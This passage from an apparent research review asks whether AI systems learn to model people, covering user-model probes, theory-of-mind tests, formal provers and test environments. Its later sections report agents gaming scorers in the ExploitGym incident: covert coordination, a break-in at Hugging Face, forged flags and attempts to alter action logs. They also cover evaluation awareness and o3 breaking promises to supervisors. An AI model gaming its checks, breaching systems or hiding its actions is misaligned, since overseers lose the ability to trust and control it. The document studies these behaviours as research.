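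Altering the representation is a stronger test than reading it, because a probe can find information that the network never uses, as with race and age in medical scans. If researchers change the activations but not the conversation, and the output changes to match, the network must be using what they changed. Chen's group both read and changed the activations, and found that the changes could steer the chatbot's answers. Garg's comparison does not cover the steering.

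Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a method specifically for making such changes. They used about 58,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations with chatbots and the rest prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and emotional state. Record the probability it gives each answer.
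2. Compress the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. Add those numbers to the activations of a second copy of the model, which sees the questions but not the conversation.
4. Adjust the compression until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

The 128 numbers then hold much of what the model had inferred about the user. To make the model treat a man as a woman, for example, the researchers took the average difference between the numbers for users it identified as women and those it identified as men, and added it to the activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, edits like this changed 78% of answers about the user to the intended value. Editing the original activations in the same way changed 21%, and random edits of the same size changed 13%. The method also beat both alternatives on two other models, by smaller margins.

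On Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time, so the model doesn't store a user as a list of separate facts. The training also rewarded this kind of influence over answers to questions about the user. Holmov and colleagues give examples of edits that changed ordinary output, such as the main character of a story or the film that the model recommended, but they don't report a success rate for such edits.

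The choice of training conversations also made a large difference in their experiment. Probes trained on prompts in which users state or strongly hint at an attribute scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 at recovering what Llama had inferred from natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70. Remembering what users say about themselves is evidently a different skill from inferring it, and models vary even in how well they remember. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that probes could recover stated attributes from a Llama model more than 90% of the time throughout a conversation, while for a model called OLMo, accuracy on age fell to 67% by the end.

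Some less artificial evidence comes from an accident during the training of Claude Opus 4.6, when an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using one network to turn activations into a written description and another to try to reconstruct the activations from it. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker. In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote a word of it.

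These descriptions often include false details, so a single one proves little, but this one led the researchers to the cause. Some of the training data paired prompts that someone had translated into English with replies still in the original language. As in the restaurant calculation, a model can predict the next word much better if it guesses something about the writer, in this case their native language, from faint clues. This commercial model had learned to do so, though nobody had set out to teach it.

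Models can also use what they have learned about particular people. In 2026, for *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names, jobs and email addresses of 280 users, along with tasks unrelated to who was asking. In one task, the model chose an action in a dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to act that way in reality. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower for well-known people in AI than for ordinary users. It was 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. In the same comparison across 24 models from several companies, 22 gave lower confidence for Askell, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

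Most of these shifts are small, and the researchers don't know why they arise. The models had the user's identity in front of them and did not have to infer it from prose. Still, the information affected answers for which it was irrelevant, and in the main experiment the models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials. (Models that recognise when they are being tested raise related questions.)

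### Beliefs, photographs and copies of a list

A model could use a person's age and gender without representing anything the person believes. The usual test for representing beliefs is the false-belief task from child psychology. In one version, John puts a book in a box and leaves, and someone else moves the book to a basket. Predicting where John will look requires tracking where he thinks the book is.

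*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 openly available models on 192 short passages of this kind, comparing the probabilities they assigned to "box" and "basket" as the last word. John sees the book move in half the passages, and only 14 models were reliably sensitive to whether he did. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The models' average was 56.4%, barely above guessing. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in model size.

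All of these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the scores don't show what is possible now. The scores fit the idea that tracking beliefs is a refinement that training adds once a model is large enough. Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models are more inclined to credit John with a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so patterns in language could be enough to produce it. But people were more sensitive than any model to what John had seen.

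Passing the test also doesn't show that a model has a general ability. In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues generated stories that varied who entered, left, spoke and moved things, and searched for the hardest ones. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and a large Llama model got none.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, studied how models succeed when they do. They worked mainly with a Qwen model with 1,920 attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They wrote pairs of stories that differed in one detail, such as whether a character saw an object move. They then copied the output of one head from the first story into the second and measured how far this pushed the model towards a different answer. Repeating this for every head showed which ones mattered.

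Two groups of attention heads stood out. Those in the middle layers detected whether the character's belief still matched the world. Those in later layers used that signal to retrieve either the old location or the new one.

The researchers ran the same test on two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, somebody photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the question is what the photograph shows. The other uses the programming language Python, in which `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list that keeps its old values when the original changes, while `b = a` gives the same list a second name. Mostly the same heads mattered in all three tasks. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with those for Python and 0.76 with those for photographs.

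The signal from one task could even replace the signal from another. Sahin and colleagues took the difference between an outdated photograph and an accurate one and added it to the middle-layer heads during a story about beliefs. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than the difference taken from beliefs did. The signal from Python had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer the other way was weaker. On Python tasks, the signal from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of Python's own signal.

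So the model handles John's belief largely as it would any outdated record. People seem to work differently, since one region of the human brain responds considerably more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the language model also has machinery only for beliefs.

By the definition used here, this counts as a psychological model, because it represents what John believes and uses that to predict him. But it is a modest one, which includes where John thinks the book is but not what he wants it for or how he would feel about losing it. The result also suggests that a system could learn part of what it needs to model minds from data that isn't about minds, such as computer code. Nobody has shown this, since Qwen's training included plenty of both kinds of data.

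### Planners that never read human text

Language models confirm the argument for one kind of system, a predictor trained on data that people made. Altering a model's internal representations of writers changes its output, and the mechanism is clear enough to calculate. The evidence is strongest for attributes such as a writer's gender or native language, and weaker for beliefs and aims.

None of this shows that a planner trained on other data would come to model people. The bits in the restaurant example come from differences between writers, and there are no writers behind AlphaZero's games against itself or the atmosphere that GraphCast predicts. A planner trained on data like that would need another reason to learn about people, such as their effect on whether its plans work, and experiments on text prediction don't test that.

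Language models also make it harder to test whether acting in the world drives a system to model humans. Many of today's planners start out as language models, including assistants that book travel and some systems that prove theorems. Such an agent already has a model of humans before it makes its first plan, so finding one inside it is no evidence that planning produced it. A fair test needs an agent that has never learned from human text or recordings and then has to deal with people. The nearest examples so far are Jha and colleagues' *Overcooked* agent and the Gigaflow drivers, and little of what they learned was specific to people.

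## Formal mathematics: whether a strictly formal task escapes

Most of today's strongest theorem provers acquire a model of humans from the text they learn from. But whether theorem proving itself gives a system any reason to model humans depends on how a machine checks the proofs, who chooses the problems, what the prover learned from, and whether it has goals beyond the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

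Lean is a programming language in which people and machines write mathematics for a computer to check. A proof in Lean is a series of steps, each of which must follow a fixed rule. Take the statement 2 + 1 = 3. If $S(x)$ means the number after $x$, then 1 is $S(0)$ and 3 is $S(2)$, and two rules about addition are enough to prove it:

$$a + 0 = a \qquad\qquad a + S(b) = S(a+b)$$

The second rule turns $2 + S(0)$ into $S(2+0)$, and the first turns that into $S(2)$, which is 3. Lean compares the symbols in each step with the rule and accepts the proof only if every step matches. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it convincing.

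In August 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using Lean. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, but it tracks these gaps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has none and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Human readers accept gaps in a proof that Lean would reject. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. One step in a short proof about randomized algorithms needs $n^k 2^{-n}$ to be less than 1, where $n$ is the length of the input. This is true of long inputs, so people accept the step, but for $k=2$ it fails at $n=3$, where the value is 9/8. Lean requires a separate argument for short inputs. It also requires a proof that a computer can carry out some simple operations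 quickly. Fortnow had considered this too obvious to mention when he wrote about the theorem in 2025, but he found it very complicated to prove in Lean.

A system trained on referees' verdicts could benefit from learning which gaps referees tend to miss, whereas one trained on Lean's verdicts has nothing similar to learn about people.

Everitt and colleagues' condition makes this precise. The prover's payoff depends only on the statement, which it can see, and the proof it submits. With both fixed, no fact about people has any connection to the payoff, so no such fact can have positive value.

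However, their definition of value assumes a planner that makes the best possible use of what it sees. Such a planner would find a proof from the statement alone whenever one exists. Real provers run out of time, so a hint about where to look helps them even if the statement already implies it. Most of the case that formal tasks don't escape the drive to model humans depends on such hints.

### Statements that don't mean what people intended

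Lean checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. Suppose someone states it in Lean as "no natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n$ above 2". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$ is a counterexample, and a prover could refute this version in one line.

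Developers have had to deal with such errors in training. When DeepSeek built a prover in 2024, it used a language model to translate competition problems into Lean. Some translations had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so a prover could prove the statement without solving the intended problem. DeepSeek had its prover try to derive a falsehood from each statement's assumptions, and discarded the statement if the prover succeeded.

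A prover can benefit from these errors by learning where they tend to occur. Suppose that 3% of the statements in a training set contain such an error, that checking for it takes a minute, and that an ordinary proof takes ten hours. Spending a minute checking each statement first would then save an average of $0.03 \times 600 = 18$ minutes per statement. If people often forget about zero, a habit of trying zero first is a very minimal behavioural model of the people who write the statements. The prover could learn this habit by trial and error, without representing anyone's intentions.

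If a prover also has to write the formal statement, someone has to judge whether it is the right one. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker result than its paper does. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result and confirmed that the two match apart from the weaker bound. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one.

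This comparison requires judgement about meaning. A system whose reward depended on that judgement would have a reason to learn what its reviewers, human or AI, look for, while a system that only has to prove a fixed statement would have no such reason.

### What the choice of problems gives away

Competition problems illustrate Kumar and Garrabrant's point, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, so the organisers choose problems that a talented teenager could solve and write up in that time. A typical true statement of the same length may have no proof that a teenager could find so quickly.

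Suppose a prover has two methods. One looks only for short proofs, takes an hour, and works whenever a short proof exists. The other takes 100 hours and always works. If 95% of competition problems have a short proof, but only 0.1% of randomly chosen true statements do, the average times are as follows.

| | Look for a short proof first | Start the long search at once |
|---|---|---|
| Competition problem | 6 hours | 100 hours |
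| Randomly chosen true statement | 100.9 hours | 100 hours |

Knowing that a problem came from a competition therefore saves 94 hours, although it has no effect on whether a proof is valid.

A prover that practises only on competition problems will learn to try short proofs first because they usually work, without having to model why they do. Recognising a problem's source is more useful when the problems come from many sources, just as recognising a laboratory's style can help a model of drug molecules.

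The wording of a problem can be useful too. One 2024 Olympiad problem concerned a snail crossing a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Organisers like to put the year into a problem, which suggests that the exact size doesn't matter, and much smaller boards do give the same answer. But trying small cases is good advice for most problems, so a prover could learn to do this without any information about organisers.

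For open problems, the most useful information is where people have already looked. Scientific American reports that the model behind one of OpenAI's proofs combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, people may spend less time on it, so an easy solution can go unnoticed. A system that had to choose its own targets could therefore look for problems that people abandoned early.

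The choice of problem matters a lot, because most attempts fail. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October 2026. These were fewer than 10% of the problems it had given its AI, so it must have tried more than 3,700. Knowing better which problems its AI could solve could have saved a lot of computing time.

People also use information about one another to decide what a prover should work on. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard rumours in September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. They then set a new model to work on the remaining ones. About 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars, proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite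 time. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof passed a check in Lean. The rumour helped people choose the problem, but the agents did not need it once they had the problem to work on.

Automatic proof checking won't stop people from choosing which theorems to publish. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow expected referees to spend less time checking proofs and more time deciding whether a theorem deserves publication. A system rewarded for publications would have reason to learn what referees find interesting, even if Lean checked every proof.

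### Provers that start from the axioms

A theorem prover can avoid relying on problems written by humans by generating its own. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) built a prover called Minimo that does this. It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model, but they started it with random weights instead of training it on human text. They gave it only the axioms of a small area of mathematics, such as arithmetic, and had it generate problems for itself.

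An untrained network would almost never produce a meaningful statement by chance, so a separate program computes which symbols could legally come next at each point, and the network chooses among them. The network then guides a search of up to 1,000 steps for a proof of each statement. Minimo produced 200 statements in each round and learned from the proofs it found.

At first Minimo could prove only 10% to 20% of its statements, because most were false or too hard. Poesia and colleagues made use of the failed searches too. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 must fail, but it may derive 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and Minimo then treats that derivation as a successful proof of a different statement. When they left this step out, Minimo ended up setting itself only easy problems.

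To keep the problems challenging, Minimo measures a proof's difficulty by how low a probability its network assigned to the steps. It labels the hardest tenth of proved statements "hard" and learns to produce more like them. Over five rounds, its longest proofs grew from 5 to 11 steps in logic, from 4 to 9 in group theory, and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic.

Poesia and colleagues also tested it on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. It proved more of them as training went on. After the last round it could prove that $S(n) + m = S(n+m)$ for all whole numbers, which requires induction.

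These are tiny results by the standards of 2026, but Minimo achieved them without any human proofs or problems. People contributed the axioms, the rules of the search and the idea that problems should be hard but provable. It is hard to see how Minimo could have learned anything about people from these, except that they are interested in arithmetic.

Minimo's inventions also show what it lacked. By the last round, its hardest conjecture in group theory was that

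$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2)))$$

where $e$ is the element that changes nothing when something is multiplied by it. The statement is true but pointless. Minimo had no way to keep a useful result and build on it, so it made problems harder by making them longer.

This limitation is severe. Suppose each theorem in a series of 20 uses the previous one twice. A prover that can refer back to earlier theorems needs 20 short proofs. One that must start from the axioms each time has to prove the first theorem $2^{19}$ (about 524,000) times to prove the last.

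A prover might not need human taste to decide which results to keep. It could keep those that shorten many later proofs, which it can measure without relying on anyone's opinion. Poesia and colleagues leave this for future work. If this method worked on a large scale, it would remove one of the best reasons to expect a strong prover to learn from people.

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, is a much stronger example in a narrower area. According to Poesia and colleagues, it used a solver designed for geometry to generate hundreds of millions of problems and solutions from the axioms. It learned only from these and became very good at Olympiad geometry problems. A system can therefore learn at least one kind of difficult mathematics without human proofs, provided that people can write a suitable solver.

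Other systems remove only some of the human material. TacticZero and rlCoP, two earlier provers, learned without human proofs but trained on problems that people had written. Absolute Zero, a 2025 method for training systems to reason, has a language model generate its own short programming problems and checks the answers by running the code, but that model has already been trained on a large amount of human text.

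While inventing a problem, a version of Absolute Zero built on the Llama language model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Neither the problem nor the check on its answer had anything to do with humans, so the idea most likely came from the text Llama was trained on.

### AlphaProof and the proofs of 2026

The most successful provers have learned from people on a large scale. DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean by hand. Together with a version of AlphaGeometry, which solved a fourth, it reached silver-medal level.

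AlphaProof first learned to predict code and mathematical text, then trained on proofs from Lean's human-written library. It then learned by trial and error, much as AlphaZero does, with Lean checking whether each attempt succeeded. For this stage, a language model had turned roughly a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

Only the last stage resembles self-play, and even its problems mostly originated with humans. AlphaProof therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn about the habits of problem setters, but whether it did is an open question. As with age and sex in medical scans, researchers could test whether the prover's activations reveal which competition a problem came from, and whether deleting that information makes the prover worse.

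The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much greater achievement. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem in which each of $n$ variables can be true or false and a solution must satisfy a list of conditions on up to three variables each. Trying every combination takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that every method must take at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time is

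$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. The exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for every such $c$, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows faster than $\log\log n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits its own refutation to an internal research version of Claude.

A system with no information about people would have had little reason to choose this problem, because the axioms do not single it out from countless other statements about algorithms. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless there are at least $2^{131071}$ variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store, so it saves no time in practice. The result is important because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. But once someone has asked the question, the proof is about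 logic and running times, not the researchers.

Claude and OpenAI's leading systems are language models, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's provers both started with a large amount of human text. In some cases their work also clearly draws on human mathematics. Anthropic notes that Andrew Wiles first proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in a 129-page paper. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to produce a Lean version of the theorem's proof, and the stages of its work carry the names of mathematicians whose ideas it used, including Wiles, Richard Taylor and Barry Mazur.

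These results show that AI can solve some of the hardest formal problems, but not that it could do so without human data. There is apparently still no equivalent of AlphaZero for mathematics as a whole. The results also don't show that modeling humans helped. Human proofs contain centuries of useful definitions and methods, and a prover could benefit from these without using anything else it had learned about the people who wrote them. Measuring how much the mathematics and the model of humans each contribute would require a prover trained on human mathematics but no other human text.

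### Goals beyond the proof

Even a prover with no human data might have reason to learn about people if, like the science system Shah imagined, it has goals beyond its immediate task. Suppose a prover can solve 40% of problems in an hour and 60% in ten hours, and a person decides how long it gets. Knowing how that person decides doesn't help if the prover can only submit proof steps. But if it can also send messages, knowing how to persuade the person to allow more time could raise its success rate by up to 20 percentage points, even though the task is just as formal.

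A prover might also have to discover that it can affect people at all. Cohen and Hutter make a relevant argument about simplicity in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider a system that learns to imitate people and contains a goal-directed part, which decides what the system should pay attention to, and ask what this part would believe about the effects of its own choices.

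The system could model its choices as affecting only the computation it belongs to, or as changing the state of a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. If no choice has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before that computation finished, both models fit everything the system has seen. The second model is more complicated because it also has to specify how each possible choice would alter a particular machine on Earth, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour the first.

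Suppose the second model takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, and the learner halves a model's initial probability for each extra bit. The second model therefore starts with about a millionth of the first model's probability. Experience won't change that ratio as long as both models predict the same observations.

Cohen and Hutter argue that connecting a system's hypothetical choices to a model of Earth always adds complexity, even if the system understands Earth well enough to know about computers, including the one it runs on. To compare options, they say, the system must work out what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and knowing what the computer did is not enough for that.

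Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what a system believes it can affect, and it does not imply that the system knows nothing about people. Both models they compare include the outside world, because the system's task is to predict humans. A prover like Minimo has no such task, so its simplest model could leave people out. A prover built from a language model has already learned about people, and the argument would at most give it reason to treat them as irrelevant to its choices.

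The argument also depends on its assumption about past effects. A prover that can search the web, run programs on other machines or ask a colleague for help has seen its actions change things outside its own computation. The simpler model no longer fits those observations, so the learner has to drop it.

### A sealed room with a person inside

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed a way to give a very capable system no incentive to influence the outside world. A computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The system displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the session, and all remaining rewards in that session are zero. The system tries to maximise its reward only for the current session, so anything that happens outside after the door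 opens comes too late to affect that reward.

The room removes most of the system's reason to influence people outside it, but leaves a strong reason to model the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that this favours correct answers only as far as the operator can recognise them. If the operator asks for a proof in ordinary English, the system could benefit from knowing which kinds of gap this person overlooks.

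The design also deliberately includes a model of a human. In some sessions a second person, the mentor, chooses the system's actions. The system keeps a range of hypotheses about how the mentor behaves, updates them as it watches, and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. Under the design's assumptions, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The system can also learn about the outside world from inside the sealed room. The operator leaves between sessions and may come back with new questions, so what happens in the room depends partly on events outside. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced system to infer that an outside world exists even without observing it directly.

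They mention that an automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks. Although proving theorems is hard, scoring a formal proof is simple, so Lean could fill that role. The system would then earn its reward for a valid proof and gain nothing by being convincing. The only people still involved would be the mentor, if the system still needed one, and whoever chose the statements to prove.

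Even then, the system might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored in memory, rather than the score it was given. It could then consider tricking the operator into doing something, after leaving the room, that would lead someone to change that number. With Lean as the scorer, the same belief would give the system a reason to think about whoever maintains the computer.

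Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the system prefer models that use little memory during a session. Tracking the outside world takes extra memory, so a strong enough preference should favour models in which the outside world stands still until the session ends. They prove that as the preference becomes stronger, the probability that the system eventually settles on a model without the dangerous belief approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with that belief needs more memory than a true model of the world. It also concerns an idealised system that no real computer could run, because it considers an enormous range of possible worlds.

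## Test environments: agents that try to learn how they are scored

In most tests that developers give AI agents, the agent reads instructions, works inside an isolated computer and submits a result, which a program scores. Although this setup looks almost as formal as a proof in Lean, the scoring program checks only what its developers thought to check, whereas Lean's rules settle what counts as a proof. The program may therefore score something different from what the instructions ask for.

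NIST, the US government's standards agency, bases its definition of cheating on this difference. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the instructions did not forbid it or the model did not understand that intent. An agent that wanted never to cheat in this sense would have to work out what the evaluator meant, while an agent that only wants points has to work out what the evaluator checks.

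### What it is worth to know the scorer

Suppose an agent has to write a program that handles dates correctly, and has time to deal with either leap years or time zones but not both. The scorer runs ten tests, worth one point each. Eight are routine, and the other two are either both about leap years or both about time zones. An agent that has to guess which will average 9 points, while one that knows will get 10. If the two tests instead covered one topic each, the agent would get 9 whichever it prepared for, so knowing this would not raise its score.

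The agent could gain that extra point by reading the scoring program, or most of it by knowing about the people who write such programs. If nine in ten of them think of leap years, preparing for leap years earns an average of 9.8. Once the agent has read the program, knowing the programmers' habits no longer helps, because by Everitt and colleagues' condition the code already contains everything those habits could reveal about the score. The agent therefore has reason to model the programmers only when the scoring program is hidden.

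An agent has more reason to study its scorer when the task is difficult. Suppose an extra hour of honest work raises the chance of full marks by 5 percentage points if the task is solvable, but doesn't raise it if the task is impossible. An hour spent studying the scorer raises the chance by 1 percentage point either way. An agent that cares only about its score should switch to studying the scorer once it is more than 80% sure that the task is impossible.

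### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof. Under the instructions, only exploiting the specified weakness would count. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give access to the flag.

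OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

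METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked. It had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Of these participants, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in access to shared systems more generally. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, compared with about 30 for solutions or records.

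OpenAI described the motive differently in its own report, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The two accounts overlap, since most of the 100 agents were interested in both the solutions and the scorer. METR's account is more specific, but its investigators had no time to check the classifications closely and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, which makes it more plausible that they were trying to learn how they were scored.

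OpenAI's figures suggest that tasks that looked impossible strongly encouraged this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that were allowed to reason more also took part more often.

Within hours, the agents could produce flags without doing the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted them. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions to check that they had used the intended weakness. They spent days trying to get round this check, which OpenAI never ran, as far as METR could tell.

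So the agents had a fair idea of what ExploitGym's designers cared about, but this was a poor guide to the program OpenAI was running. In terms of the example with dates, they used what they knew about the authors because they could not see the code.

The agents directed nearly all of their effort at a program. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. Whenever METR saw them give a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents did occasionally consider people. One thought about emailing a researcher to request access to a private dataset, worried that this could be seen as manipulation, and asked the other agents for consent. METR reports that ethical concerns stopped the plan.

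### Whether models recognise a test

An agent that tries to learn how it is scored must first recognise that someone is scoring it. The ExploitGym agents could do this easily because their instructions described a test. Researchers have also studied whether models can recognise a test when they aren't told about it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests, made by Joe Needham and colleagues in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. The human baseline was 0.92 overall, higher than any model tested.

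Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a pool of 20 that best brought out its ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of the three large companies scored higher than its predecessors, and all three companies have since released newer ones. The 0.89 can't be compared directly with the human baseline, because this study used different transcripts and had no human participants.

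These scores also reflect things other than recognising a test. In real conversations, the choice of AI writing the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings. Every judging model rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so the models were partly responding to an AI's style. Li and colleagues also treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because asking "was this a test?" suggests that it might have been.

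Some of the questions are really about the person making the request, such as whether that person already seems to know what a good answer would look like, or whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. A model that can answer these has inferred something about the requester's purpose, which is part of modeling a person's psychology. A model may also work out what a test is for, beyond recognizing that it is a test. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), earlier researchers found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

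Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that models recognize tests, without asking the models themselves. They compared the activations of six openly available models under prompts stating that the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They used the difference to build a probe, then tested it on real conversations and on questions from an honesty test. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated the two with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test.

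The probe's success is modest, and some of it may come from differences in style and subject between test questions and ordinary conversation. The probe's reading was also almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. But when the researchers shifted the activations towards the "evaluator" side, several models mentioned tests more often, so this information can affect what a model writes.

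### Pressure from the task or knowledge from text

Two explanations could account for agents' interest in their scorers. One is that the task itself produces the interest. Whenever the score differs from the written task, agents earn points by paying attention to the scorer, and training strengthens whatever earns points. The other is that the models had already learned about exams, examiners and trick questions from human text, and a test merely brings this knowledge out.

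If the task produces the interest, an agent that was never trained on text could also acquire it and be driven to model people. If the interest comes from text, the July incident is another example of what language models learn about the people who wrote their training data.

The clearest evidence for the second explanation comes from Heidari and colleagues' tests on two Olmo models, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The probe worked to some extent on versions that had only learned to predict text. It worked better after the developers trained the models on example replies, and about equally well after later stages. The ExploitGym agents also got their mistaken idea of the scorer from a paper, which an agent without language could not have read.

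For the first explanation, there is good evidence that interest in scoring grows during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens those that score well. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that a model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one such training run and 20.6% late in it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study metagaming, their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the story the task presents. According to OpenAI's account of the study, metagaming increased during training for capability, across alignment tests, capability tests and games.

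Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this kind of reasoning "convergently useful", which is close to saying that modelling the scorer is instrumentally convergent. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response that quotes the phrase, expresses doubt that the published transcripts show metagaming at all. Written reasoning is weak evidence either way, since a model can mention its scorer and then ignore it, or act on a belief about the scorer without mentioning it.

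Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented papers, articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, neither of which had received safety training.

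| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

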